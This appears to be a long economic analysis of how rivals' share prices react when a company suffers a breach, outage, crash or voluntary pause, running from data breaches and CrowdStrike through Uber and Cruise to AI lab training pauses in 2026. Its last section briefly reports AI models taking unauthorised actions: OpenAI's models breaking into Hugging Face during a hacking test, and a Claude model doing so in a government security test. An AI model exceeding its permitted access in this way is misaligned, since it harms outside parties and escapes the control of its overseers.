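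Whether rivals gain or suffer from a breach may depend on its severity. *Data Privacy* (Martin, Borah and Palmatier, 2017) reports an event study of breaches affecting 414 listed companies. Breaches generally hurt close rivals too, but more severe breaches hurt them less, and the paper argues that a very severe one can leave rivals better off. A huge breach gets enough publicity to make customers leave the breached company, and it looks more like one company's failure than a risk that every company runs.

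Air crashes showed the reverse, with rivals losing after large disasters and gaining after small ones, possibly because frightened travellers can stay at home, while few people will give up shopping or banking over a breach. The Target case doesn't fit this argument well, because the breach was among the largest at the time and other retailers still lost value.

Zafar and colleagues compared accounts rather than share prices, using two measures of profit and two of cost. Their sample was 119 companies breached between 1997 and 2007 and 867 competitors of similar size. For each measure, they predicted the following year's figure from the company's own earlier result and the change in its industry. They found no sign that rivals gained at a breached company's expense. In three of their 16 comparisons, the breached companies and their competitors both did better than predicted, which they call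 upward contagion. They suggest that a breach alerts companies across an industry, which then run more efficiently.

This is weak evidence for either conclusion. The test checked for differences between the breached companies and the competitors, not whether the breach changed the competitors' results. With 16 comparisons and a 10% threshold, one or two would pass by chance. The result for data theft, the type most relevant here, also contains an apparent error. Its test statistic of −1.60 normally means a probability of about 11% that chance alone would produce such a difference, but the paper prints 0.00. The results also cover a whole year, and the collapse and recovery of internet companies in that period could easily hide the effect of a breach.

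### Two corrections that weaken the evidence

The most serious challenge to this research is *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, by Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues. They studied 167 incidents at 73 North American companies between 2012 and 2022, and found that the companies' shares lost an average of 0.74% over three days, close to what Kamiya and colleagues found. Maréchal and Celeny's team disagrees with earlier researchers about whether a loss of this size can be distinguished from chance, and makes two corrections to the usual test.

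One correction is for event-induced variance. The usual test compares a share's movement after a hack with its movements on ordinary days. But news of a hack can make shares move more than usual in both directions, because some incidents turn out worse than investors feared and others turn out harmless. The correction therefore measures the spread from the incidents themselves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 companies lose 0.8% on average, and that a share normally moves about 3% over three days. The noise in the average is then 0.3%, and the loss is 2.7 times the noise, which is statistically significant. If shares typically move 6% around a hack, the noise is 0.6% and the loss is only 1.3 times the noise, which is not significant.

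The other correction is for correlated returns, the same problem that weakened the evidence from Japanese nuclear companies after Fukushima. If *n* companies have an average correlation of *r*, the noise in their average is larger than the simple calculation suggests by a factor of

√(1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Even a tiny correlation matters when there are many companies. Maréchal and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.012, but it raises the noise by about a quarter among the 48 companies for which they report each correction's effect separately. Those companies had 126 incidents and an average loss of 0.84%.

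| Test | Average loss relative to its noise (t-statistic) |
|---|---|
| No correction | −2.58 |
| Corrected for correlated returns | −2.10 |
| Corrected for both | −1.23 |

The loss is statistically significant at the customary threshold in the first two tests but not in the last. The variance correction accounts for most of the drop in significance. Based on the figures, shares appear to have moved about 1.7 times as much around an incident as they normally do.

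The correlation correction may be too strict here. It suits companies measured on the same date, but these incidents were spread over nearly nine years, and the fact that two shares move together on a given day is little evidence that their returns in different years are correlated. Even without that correction, the result would still not be significant at the 5% level, because the variance correction alone would shrink the statistic to roughly −1.5.

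Hacks may still hurt shareholders. The best estimate is a loss of about 0.8%, though the corrected test is compatible with anything from a loss of a little over 2% to a gain of about 0.5%. This range casts doubt on the confidence of earlier researchers. Maréchal and colleagues point out that two of the best-known studies, by Campbell and colleagues (2003) and Gordon and colleagues (2011), made neither correction.

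Maréchal and colleagues did not test competitors, but the same problems affect studies of competitors to different degrees. The Target study has the greatest risk of correlated returns because it measured all 168 retailers on the same date, in the week before Christmas. If their unexplained returns had a correlation of 0.1, the noise in their average would be about four times what a simple test assumes. The finding that some retailers lost more than others is more reliable because anything that affected all of them that day cancels out in the comparison. Kamiya and colleagues combined the competitors into a single portfolio for each attack, which removes most of the correlation problem, but these portfolios may still have been unusually volatile around the attacks.

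Maréchal and colleagues make an exception for data breaches, with an average loss of 1.3%, and single out health companies, with a loss of 5.2%. Neither result meets the standard they apply to everyone else, because both come from ordinary tests without the corrections. They compared eleven types of incident, so at least one was likely to look significant at the 10% level by chance. The estimate for health companies was not significant even at that level in the main analysis.

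Results over longer periods are inconclusive. ISS-Corporate, which sells assessments of cyber risk, reports in *Discerning Cyber Risk* that American companies with significant incidents between 2022 and 2024 trailed the market by up to 4.9% after 250 trading days. An error of 0.02% a day in forecasting their returns would produce a gap of about that size.

### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike is a security company whose main product, Falcon, monitors computers for signs of attack. On 19 July 2024, a faulty Falcon update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals around the world. CrowdStrike caused the failure itself, so there was no attacker who might target its rivals next, and several other companies sold close substitutes. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 80 minutes and kept selling Falcon, so this is another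 accident that did not lead to a pause.

Investors expected rivals to gain. CrowdStrike's shares fell about 11% that day, a Friday, and another 13% on Monday. On the Friday, shares in SentinelOne, a smaller company with a very similar product, rose about 8% and those of Palo Alto Networks rose about 2%, while the American market fell by less than 1%. These are raw one-day price changes, but even if SentinelOne's shares ordinarily moved 3% a day for company-specific reasons, an 8% rise in a falling market would be hard to attribute to chance.

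SentinelOne's gain was modest in dollar terms because CrowdStrike was worth roughly twelve times as much. SentinelOne's shareholders gained around $0.5 billion on a day when CrowdStrike's lost around $9 billion.

Contagion was also plausible. Rival products ran in the core of Windows too, where one error can crash the whole computer, so the same accident could have happened to them. Microsoft later began working with security companies on ways to run their software outside the core, which means extra work for all of them. Investors evidently thought these risks mattered less than the chance to win CrowdStrike's customers.

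Few of those customers moved. CrowdStrike reported keeping 97% of its existing subscription revenue in the quarter to October 2024, less than half a percentage point below the previous figure. But it found it harder to sell more, adding $153 million of annual subscription revenue in that quarter, compared with $223 million a year earlier, partly because it was giving customers extra products to make up for the outage. Little of the difference went to SentinelOne, which added about $54 million, compared with $52 million a year earlier. Microsoft, which also sells a rival product, does not publish comparable figures.

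Replacing security software on thousands of computers takes months and can itself cause disruption, and many CrowdStrike customers had contracts with a year or more to run. Those contracts could have only delayed the losses. But the company's shares, which had fallen by more than a third by early August, were back above their old level in November. By July 2025, when all customers on one-year contracts had been able to leave, CrowdStrike was still keeping 97% of its subscription revenue.

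## Self-driving car companies that stopped testing after a crash

Uber and Cruise, two developers of self-driving cars, each took their cars off the road after a crash while competitors were free to continue. They are the closest parallel to an AI lab that pauses, because both were still developing an AI system and stood to lose development time more than immediate sales. CrowdStrike, by contrast, kept selling its product after the 2024 outage.

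### Uber's crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona (National Transportation Safety Board, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019). An operator sat behind the wheel, but police video showed her looking away from the road until seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2018).

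Uber halted its tests in Tempe, Pittsburgh, San Francisco and Toronto the day after the fatal crash, according to *Uber Halts All Self-Driving Car Testing After Fatal Accident* (Korosec, 2018). The pause was unilateral, since no government had ordered it. A week later, Arizona suspended Uber's permission to test on public roads. Uber also told California that it would not renew its permit there, which expired at the end of the month, Autoblog (2018) reported.

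Arizona's order covered only Uber, although the state had little basis for judging whether other companies were safer. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that Arizona officials had collected no safety information from the companies testing there, and that Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents since September 2016.

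Two other companies, Toyota and the chipmaker Nvidia, chose to stop testing. Toyota said the crash had affected its test drivers, according to Carscoops, and Nvidia suspended its tests on 27 March. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, kept going. Within a week of the crash, its chief executive, John Krafcik, said Waymo's technology would have coped with the situation in Tempe. Waymo was thus willing to compete on safety, which Airbus avoided doing with Boeing during the 737 MAX grounding. On the day Nvidia stopped, Waymo announced plans to buy up to 20,000 Jaguar cars. In December it opened a paid service in the Phoenix suburbs, in the same metropolitan area as Tempe.

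### Nvidia's share price

Uber was not yet publicly traded, so the clearest share-price evidence comes from Nvidia. Nvidia was developing its own self-driving technology, and Uber had chosen Nvidia's chips for its fleet earlier that year. On 19 March, after news of the crash and Uber's halt, Nvidia's shares were trading near their low for the day, according to The Fly's *Nvidia declines after self-driving Uber car kills pedestrian* (2018).

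Eight days later, Nvidia announced that it was suspending its own self-driving tests. Its shares had been rising that day but fell after the news and were soon down 4%, a loss of nearly $6 billion in market value, Sage and Rai reported for Reuters. The shares closed down 7.8%.

The general market decline explains between a third and a little over half of Nvidia's fall. The S&P 500 index of large American companies lost 1.7% that day. If Nvidia's shares normally moved 1.5 to 2 times as much as the index, the market accounts for a fall of 2.6% to 3.4%, leaving an abnormal return of −5.2% to −4.4%. The Nasdaq index, which has more technology companies, lost 2.9%. If Nvidia normally moved 1.5 times as much as the Nasdaq, the abnormal return is about −3.4%. If Nvidia's unexplained movement was about 2% a day, these estimates are between 1.7 and 2.6 standard deviations from zero, so chance is hard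 to rule out.

These estimates may be too small, because technology shares fell that afternoon and Nvidia's announcement may have contributed. But there was other bad news too, as federal investigators were looking into a separate fatal Tesla crash that happened in California on 23 March. Tesla's shares fell nearly 5% on that news, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Stock Crashes After Model X Fatality & Fire* (2018).

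The smallest of the three estimates of Nvidia's loss is about $5 billion, roughly nine times its annual revenue from the whole car industry. That is a large loss for a temporary halt to road tests, especially since Nvidia kept collecting data with manually driven cars. Investors may have taken the suspension as a sign that self-driving cars were further off than they had thought, much as some seem to take a voluntary recall as a sign of a serious fault. If so, most of the loss was contagion from Uber's crash, which Nvidia's pause brought to investors' attention.

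Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he expected investment in self-driving technology to rise after the crash. At the end of May, the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed to put $2.25 billion into Uber's rival Cruise, which General Motors (GM) controlled, and GM's shares rose about 13% that day.

### From Uber's pause to its exit

Uber closed its Arizona programme in May 2018 and dismissed 300 test drivers, but planned to resume testing in Pittsburgh. It did so in December, nine months after the crash, with a few cars on a short route. In April 2019, despite the crash and the pause, Toyota, SoftBank and the parts maker Denso agreed to invest $1 billion in Uber's self-driving programme, at a valuation of $7.25 billion.

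Uber gave up its self-driving programme in December 2020, handing it to the self-driving company Aurora in exchange for shares. The deal valued the programme at about $4 billion, and Uber also invested $400 million in Aurora. By then the pandemic had reduced demand for Uber's ordinary rides, and the company needed to stop losing money.

Uber probably did not lose a leading position by pausing, because it was already far behind. The New York Times reported within days of the crash that Uber's cars in Arizona were struggling to go 13 miles between interventions by the human operator. Waymo's cars had averaged about 5,600 miles in California. The companies counted interventions differently and drove on different roads, but these differences can hardly explain a gap of several hundredfold.

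### Cruise in October 2023

Cruise was in a much stronger position when it stopped. At its height, it ran robotaxis (driverless taxis) in San Francisco, Austin, Houston and Phoenix, according to *GM will no longer fund Cruise's robotaxi development* (Wessling, 2024). Waymo was then open to the public in only two cities.

People often run together four events from that October.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
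| 2 October | A human driver in San Francisco hits a pedestrian and throws her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car runs her over, stops, then drags her about 20 feet while pulling over |
| 3 October | Cruise briefs officials without mentioning the dragging, and omits it from a written report to the federal regulator |
| 24 October | California suspends Cruise's permits to operate without a human driver |
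| 26 October | Cruise pauses its driverless cars across the country |

The human driver caused the first collision, and Cruise's car could not have avoided the second. But its software misclassified the impact as one from the side, so the car pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. Cruise later published a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the meetings with officials on 3 October. Cruise tried to show officials a video of the whole event and let them draw their own conclusions. In three meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept them from seeing it properly, and nobody from Cruise told them what they had missed.

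The review Cruise commissioned found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead, but it called the suspension the result of a "self-inflicted wound". Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for giving the regulator a false record with intent to influence its investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California.

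The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cites rules on vehicles that are unsafe for the public and on manufacturers that misrepresent safety information as grounds for suspending Cruise's permits. The suspension had no end date, and Cruise would get its permits back only once the department was satisfied. Cruise could still test in California with a safety driver.

After California stopped Cruise's driverless operations in the state, the company paused them elsewhere too. Cruise said it was doing so "proactively" and that its priority was to rebuild public trust, Fortune (2023) reported. It later stopped its supervised and manually driven cars as well. Both of these later stops were voluntary, unlike the one in California.

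### GM cuts its losses

Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November, and in December the company laid off 900 people, about a quarter of its staff, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). GM then said it would spend about $1 billion less on Cruise in 2024 than in 2023.

GM kept funding Cruise at first. It put in another $850 million in June 2024, and for more than a year its executives said Cruise's robotaxis would soon be back (Mathews, 2024). Cruise returned some cars to the road with people at the wheel, but it never reopened driverless rides to the public. On 10 December 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business and move Cruise's engineers to work on driver-assistance systems.

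GM had put more than $10 billion into Cruise since buying it in 2016 when it decided to stop funding the company's robotaxi development. It expected the decision to save over $1 billion a year, according to Panday (2024), in *General Motors plans to no longer fund Cruise's robo-taxi development*.

### Why GM's and Alphabet's shares say little

Cruise and Waymo had no listed shares, so researchers would have to use their parent companies' share prices, but neither is much use for October 2023.

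On the day California suspended Cruise, GM also published its quarterly results and withdrew its profit forecast because of strikes. Its shares touched a three-year low before recovering to trade 1.8% up (Malay Mail, 2023). That same day, 5,000 workers walked out of one of GM's most profitable factories (Krisher, 2023, *The same day GM posted a $3 billion quarterly profit*). GM's shares fell 8% over that week, which also included Cruise's pause, and rose 9% the next (GM Authority, 2023). The rebound is more likely due to the tentative deal GM reached with the union in that second week than to anything at Cruise.

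Alphabet published its results on the evening of 24 October, and its shares fell 9.5% the next day because investors were disappointed with its cloud-computing business. Even without that news, a gain for Waymo from Cruise's suspension would have been hard to detect in Alphabet's share price. Alphabet was worth about $1.7 trillion, so a $5 billion increase in Waymo's value would have raised Alphabet's shares by 0.3%, well within their ordinary daily movement.

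The effect of GM's withdrawal in December 2024 is also hard to measure. GM closed at $52.74 on 10 December and $52.04 on 11 December, the first full trading day after the announcement, according to GM Authority's *GM Stock Value Falls 2 Percent During Week Of December 9* (2024). That 1.3% fall came on a day when the S&P 500 rose 0.8%. A gap of about two points could easily be chance, but it gives no sign that shareholders were relieved. Alphabet rose about 5.5% that day, adding more than $100 billion in value. Investors had valued all of Waymo at about $45 billion that autumn, so Cruise's exit can explain only a small part of the rise. Google also released a new version of its Gemini AI model that day.

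Event studies of rivals after self-driving crashes are hard to find, probably because there have been few serious crashes and few listed companies to measure. *Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) comes closest. It examines 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and finds that they lowered those companies' value, but this result does not show how competitors fared.

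### Waymo after Cruise

Waymo's growth after 2023 is easier to see. The figures for rides are its own.

| Year | Rides | Places open to the public | New money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About 700,000 | 2 | |
| 2024 | About 4 million | 3 | $5.6 billion, at a valuation of about $45 billion |
| 2025 | About 15 million | 5 | |
| 2026 | Over 400,000 a week in February | 14 in September | $16 billion in February, at $126 billion; $5 billion of debt in October |

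Waymo reached 14 cities when it opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). By October it had 4,000 vehicles and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*).

Little of this growth can have come from Cruise's passengers, because Waymo already had more customers than its cars could serve. When it opened its San Francisco service to everyone in June 2024, eight months after Cruise's suspension, nearly 300,000 people had joined the waiting list. Like Airbus with its full order book, Waymo lacked the capacity to take on many of a competitor's customers quickly. It later grew in cities such as Los Angeles and Atlanta, where Cruise had no public service when it was suspended. Cruise's absence may have helped Waymo more by leaving it without a comparable American competitor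 for investors, engineers and city partnerships, but that benefit is difficult to measure.

There were also signs that Cruise's suspension could hurt its rivals. On the day of the suspension, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, repeated the city's demand that the state reverse its approval of unlimited expansion for self-driving cars (San Francisco City Attorney, *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles*, 2023). A reversal would have restricted Waymo too. The state instead allowed Waymo to expand to Los Angeles and south of San Francisco in March 2024, just over four months later, despite local objections.

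After the 2018 crashes, AAA, the American motorists' association, found that 73% of drivers would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car, up from 63% in late 2017, according to The Verge's *Self-driving car crashes put a dent in consumer trust, poll says*. AAA's Greg Brannon said any incident with a self-driving car was likely to shake trust in the technology, according to CNN's *Distrust in self-driving cars on the rise after crashes, AAA says*. AAA asked about self-driving cars in general, so the answers should reflect any loss of trust in Waymo.

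AAA's other surveys make this less clear. The share of frightened drivers had been 78% in early 2017, before either fatal crash, so the 2018 figure was a partial return to that level. The share rose from 55% to 68% between 2022 and 2023, well before Cruise's accident, and was 66% in the first survey after it. It evidently changes a good deal for reasons other than these crashes. If the Cruise crash frightened people away from driverless cars, the effect was too small to show in that survey or in Waymo's ride numbers.

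### Whether the pause cost Cruise its place

GM's explanation partly supports the claim that Cruise lost its place by pausing. GM cited the time and resources needed to expand and "an increasingly competitive robotaxi market", according to ABC News' *GM to retreat from robotaxis and stop funding its Cruise*. Competition had grown while Cruise was away. Waymo went from about 10,000 paid rides a week in mid-2023 to more than 150,000 in autumn 2024. It announced its expansion to Miami the week before GM announced its retreat, according to Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled*.

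But Cruise's absence had several causes, and the voluntary pause was probably not the most important. Cruise had lost the right to run driverless cars in San Francisco, its home city and main market, two days before it paused anywhere else. If it had kept driving in Texas and Arizona, it still could not have run driverless cars in California, and federal investigators would still have been investigating it. Cruise did lose driving experience by pausing voluntarily, since it could have kept testing with safety drivers, even in California.

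Withholding information seems to have led to a harsher suspension than the crash alone would have. After a Cruise car collided with a fire engine in August 2023, California only halved the company's permitted fleet from 300 cars, according to NACS's *Cruise Self-Driving Cars Suspended in San Francisco* (2023). Two months later, after a second crash, it stopped them all. The second crash was also more serious, so it's unclear from this comparison how much of the harsher response was due to the missing facts. Still, a review that Cruise itself paid for blamed the suspension on how the company's leaders had dealt with regulators.

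GM's finances provide another explanation for why it abandoned Cruise's robotaxi plans. Its chief executive, Mary Barra, told analysts that it would take "quite a bit of capital" to deploy, maintain and grow a robotaxi business, according to RetailWire's *General Motors Abandons Cruise Robotaxi Plans* (2024). GM also faced higher labour costs after the strikes. Carmakers were already losing patience with robotaxis. In October 2022, Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, the self-driving company they owned together, without any preceding accident or pause, because they did not expect it to make money soon enough.

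She was right about the capital. In the third quarter of 2026, the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). Even the leading robotaxi company still needed a parent that could bear such losses. Without the crash, GM might have kept paying for a few more years, but it is far from certain that it would have paid for as long as Alphabet has.

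Losing permission to operate can also do more lasting harm than losing time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two companies each have 100 robotaxis and double their fleets every year. One pauses for three months, then resumes the same growth. Two years after the pause began, it has 336 cars and its rival has 400, so it is still three months behind. But suppose the paused company also loses staff, funding and its regulator's trust, and its fleet then doubles only every two years. It would have 183 cars at the two-year mark, less than half its rival's fleet, and would keep falling further behind.

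Cruise was much closer to the second company. It lost its chief executive, a quarter of its staff and about $1 billion of its yearly budget, and it could not decide for itself when to return to San Francisco. A company that pauses before a regulator intervenes, and tells the regulator everything it knows, is more likely to lose only the three months. Uber paused before a regulator intervened in 2018, but Arizona still suspended its testing a week later.

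## The AI labs' incidents and pauses of 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, both paused part of their training after their models took unauthorised actions. No government ordered these pauses, so they resemble Uber's in 2018 more than Cruise's suspension in California. Like Cruise, neither lab had listed shares at the time, which makes the pauses hard to study because investors could react only by trading shares in related companies.

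| News | First chance to trade on it |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 21 July: OpenAI discloses that its models breached Hugging Face | 22 July |
| Tuesday 18 August: OpenAI announces a two-week pause of part of its training | The last hours of 18 August |
| By Wednesday 2 September: Anthropic reveals a pause of several weeks | 2 September at the latest |
| Saturday 12 September: the heads of both labs call for a general slowdown | 14 September |
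| By Saturday 26 September: OpenAI announces a second stop | 28 September |

### Shares that stand in for the labs

A proxy stock is the stock of a listed investor, supplier or customer of an unlisted lab, whose price is used to stand in for the lab's. The usual proxies for OpenAI are SoftBank and Microsoft, which own parts of it; Oracle and CoreWeave, which supply it with computing power; and the chipmaker Nvidia. Their prices mostly reflect what investors expect to happen to OpenAI itself.

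To measure whether rivals gain, a researcher needs competing labs with publicly traded shares. Alphabet and Meta train their own models but earn most of their money from advertising. Amazon's share price is harder to interpret, because the company has invested in Anthropic and also rents out computing power. The share prices of the Chinese labs Zhipu and MiniMax come closest to a direct measure, because both companies have traded in Hong Kong since January 2026 and do little besides build AI models.

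Stocks that serve as proxies for OpenAI fell after news spread on 28 April that it had missed its internal targets for users and revenue. No safety incident was involved, but the falls show how these stocks behave when investors lose confidence in OpenAI. SoftBank closed 9.9% lower in Tokyo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Market slumps as OpenAI reportedly misses internal targets for active users*. Before the American market opened, Oracle and CoreWeave were each down 5%, AMD 4% and Nvidia 1%. Oracle's fall had the most obvious explanation, since OpenAI had promised to buy $300 billion of computing power from it.

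Microsoft's stock did not fall that morning, although Tom's Hardware puts the company's stake in OpenAI at 27%. Microsoft's size probably explains this. If OpenAI is worth $850 billion and bad news cuts that by 5%, or $42.5 billion, Microsoft's share of the loss is about $11.5 billion. If Microsoft is worth $3 trillion, that is less than 0.4% of its value, too little to distinguish from ordinary daily price changes.

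SoftBank is a more sensitive proxy because OpenAI makes up much more of its value. It was building up a stake of about 13%, and its market value was about ¥30.9 trillion (roughly $190 billion) in early August, according to *利空突袭，万亿巨头直线跳水，日本股市下挫* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial newspaper 证券时报. The same 5% fall in OpenAI's value would cost SoftBank about $5.5 billion, or 2.9% of its market value.

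But SoftBank's shares often move by more than that for other reasons. In the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻, *软银集团跌逾6%* (2026) reports a fall of more than 6% in early trading on 17 July, *软银集团股价跌超5%* (2026) a fall of more than 5% on 24 July, and *软银集团股价上涨14%* (2026) a rise of 14% on 31 July. If the unexplained part of SoftBank's daily share-price movement has a standard deviation of 4%, a 2.9% loss is well within the noise.

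SoftBank's shares also move on news about OpenAI's planned stock market listing, because a listing would let SoftBank turn its stake into cash. On 26 June, SoftBank led Tokyo stocks lower after reports that OpenAI might delay the listing, according to News On Japan's *Nikkei Tumbles As AI Rally Reverses*. The Nikkei index lost 4.15% that day. Rumours of a delay came up again on 7 August, when SoftBank's shares fell more than 6% at their lowest point after the company reported an 18% drop in quarterly profit.

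Constantin reported that OpenAI was slowing work on Astra on that second date, so a researcher could easily mistake SoftBank's fall that day for a reaction to a leaked pause. The fall probably came before the report, because it happened during the Tokyo morning, when it was the middle of the night in Europe and the previous evening in America. SoftBank's results and the rumours are enough to explain the fall.

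### The disclosure of 21 July

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI said that its own models had broken into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face had reported the break-in the week before, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026), but the involvement of OpenAI's models was new information. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident", and its chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed it, according to Sinkewicz's *OpenAI says AI model hacked another company's systems during internal test* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026) appeared at 6:23 p.m. New York time, more than two hours after the stock market closed. Unless OpenAI's statement came out much earlier than the coverage, 22 July was the first full day on which investors could respond.

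The stock market showed no clear reaction. The S&P 500 fell 0.14% and the Nasdaq 0.57%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as market awaits key earnings* (2026). Neither that article nor the Reuters report *S&P 500, Nasdaq close lower as investors await technology earnings* (2026), published in The Straits Times, mentions OpenAI among the causes of the decline. They name tariffs, a 3% rise in oil prices and the company results due that evening.

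The fall in communication services shares is weak evidence of contagion. The sector, which contains Alphabet and Meta, fell 1.29%, more than any other in the S&P 500, but Alphabet was about to publish its results, and investors were already uneasy because it had delayed an important AI model. The chip index rose that day, while software shares fell. Investors probably weren't worried about a general retreat from AI, because they bought shares in companies that make AI servers. Super Micro gained nearly 20% after reporting more than $60 billion in new orders, which also lifted the shares of its competitors Dell and Hewlett Packard Enterprise.

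Microsoft's stock return that day would be hard to interpret in any case, because other news could also have affected it. *Fortune Tech* listed the OpenAI story alongside new Chinese restrictions on AI and a deal between Microsoft and the French lab Mistral (Nusca, 2026).

A longer event window doesn't help, because any effect of the Hugging Face disclosure on Alphabet would be tiny beside the effect of other news. By the morning of 24 July, headlines in 每日经济新闻 reported that the seven largest American technology companies had lost nearly $800 billion in value and that Google had raised its planned investment for the year to between $195 billion and $205 billion.

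Investors may have reacted so little to an incident that alarmed many AI researchers because OpenAI lost no sales that day. The news that hit OpenAI's suppliers in April was about customers and revenue. Investors may also have assumed that the government would not respond with new rules. The lack of a reaction is therefore weak evidence that the incident harmed nobody, though it does suggest that no large loss spread through the industry overnight.

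### OpenAI's pause in August

OpenAI announced its first pause while American markets were open. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported the news at 2:23 p.m. New York time, about an hour and a half before trading closed.

OpenAI paused only some of its training, less than the headlines suggested. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the company's largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, were still on hold, but smaller runs and work on customer products continued. OpenAI told reporters that the Hugging Face break-in had made its new safeguards more urgent but had not directly prompted them.

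ChatGPT customers therefore had no new reason to leave. Rivals could gain only lead time, and part of the pause was already over when they heard about it. Toyota's 2010 halt, by contrast, emptied showrooms and gave competitors something to advertise against.

Forlini reports expert estimates that OpenAI spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing power to investigate the hack, a trivial amount for a company that was reportedly preparing to list at a value of around a trillion dollars. The new safeguards are more expensive, adding an average of 20% to the computing power that some parts of training need, according to Forlini. They would add up to $200 million to the cost of a hypothetical $1 billion training run. This extra cost continues after the pause ends, and rivals benefit from it for as long as they don't adopt similar safeguards.

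Share prices show no clear reaction here either. On 19 August, the first full trading day after the announcement, the S&P 500 rose 0.2%. ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 8/19/2026* (2026) attributes the rise to a government plan to buy back more of its bonds, along with good company profits. Trading on the afternoon of the announcement is also hard to interpret, because the yield on 30-year government bonds had hit a 19-year high that day.

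Some AI shares did fall on the 19th. Broadcom and AMD, which make chips for AI, lost about 4% each, according to the Korean market report *뉴욕증시, 美 장기금리 하락에 반등⋯국제유가는 나흘째 상승* (설, 2026). The report attributes the falls to a Wall Street Journal article on OpenAI's widening losses and does not mention the pause. The pause could have contributed, since a longer one would mean fewer chips sold, but there is no way to separate the two effects using that day's prices. South Korea's Kospi index, which depends heavily on two memory-chip makers, was down 5.7% that day, according to the Associated Press' *U.S. stocks look to halt their 3-day slide* (2026), but the same turmoil in bonds and oil was affecting markets everywhere.

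Neither American market report gives a return for SoftBank, Oracle, CoreWeave or Alphabet on 19 August. Falls of 5% to 10%, like those in April, would probably have made the news if reporters had linked them to OpenAI's pause. One could reasonably expect a two-week delay at a competitor to raise Alphabet's shares by about 1% at most, and a gain that small would not have made the news.

### Anthropic's pause

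Anthropic revealed its own pause about two weeks later. According to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in late July. In one, a Claude model took unauthorised actions during a security test run by a British government institute.

The dates suggest that the two labs' pauses overlapped in August. Neither lab made its pause depend on the other's, but the competitive effects partly offset each other. OpenAI lost little ground to Anthropic if Anthropic was paused too. Investors who heard about OpenAI's pause on 18 August could not have known about the overlap, and may have expected Anthropic to gain more than it did.

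Nolan records no share-price reaction to Anthropic's announcement, and a visible one would have been surprising. Amazon and Alphabet, Anthropic's best-known listed backers, are far too large for a delay of a few weeks there to show in their share prices. A lab can also keep selling finished models while it pauses the training of future ones, and Anthropic released a new model at almost the same time as the announcement, according to a 2 September headline that appears beside a Chinese business outlet's report, *港股大模型双雄大跌，新融资与海外巨头“减速”信号冲击* (吕, 2026).

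The labs also seem to have put pressure on each other, somewhat like the nuclear utilities after Three Mile Island. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a letter asking the American government to help create a way to slow development if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it within hours. Nolan describes two companies competing to look attentive to safety while trying not to slow down so much that customers switch to a better model. If customers reward a reputation for safety, a pause could win a lab some business as well as lose it some.

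### The call for a general slowdown

The clearest market reaction of the year followed a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who called on Saturday 12 September for stronger safety measures and a slowdown in AI development. Altman backed him, and so did Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI lab xAI. Trading resumed on Monday 14 September.

The closing prices below are from *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (Choe, 2026), and the morning prices in New York are from *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026). 吕 reported the Hong Kong prices around midday.

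| Shares | Change on 14 September | Time |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | −10.7% | Close |
| Nvidia | −3.4% | Close |
| SpaceX | −2% | Close |
| Intuit, Autodesk and Adobe (software) | +5.3% to +7.8% | Close |
| S&P 500 | −0.5% | Close |
| Intel, AMD and Marvell (chips) | −5% to −6% | Morning |
| Amazon | −1.6% | Morning |
| Alphabet | almost +2% | Morning |
| Microsoft | +1.6% | Morning |
| Meta | +1.4% | Morning |
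| Zhipu | more than −10% | Lowest point |
| MiniMax | more than −6% | During trading |

Nvidia's fall looks less dramatic after allowing for the market. If its shares normally move 1.5 to 2 times as much as the S&P 500, the market accounts for a fall of 0.7% to 1%, which leaves an abnormal return of about −2.5%. With ordinary noise of 2% a day, that could be chance. (Nvidia also pulled the index down itself, so the true figure is a little larger.)

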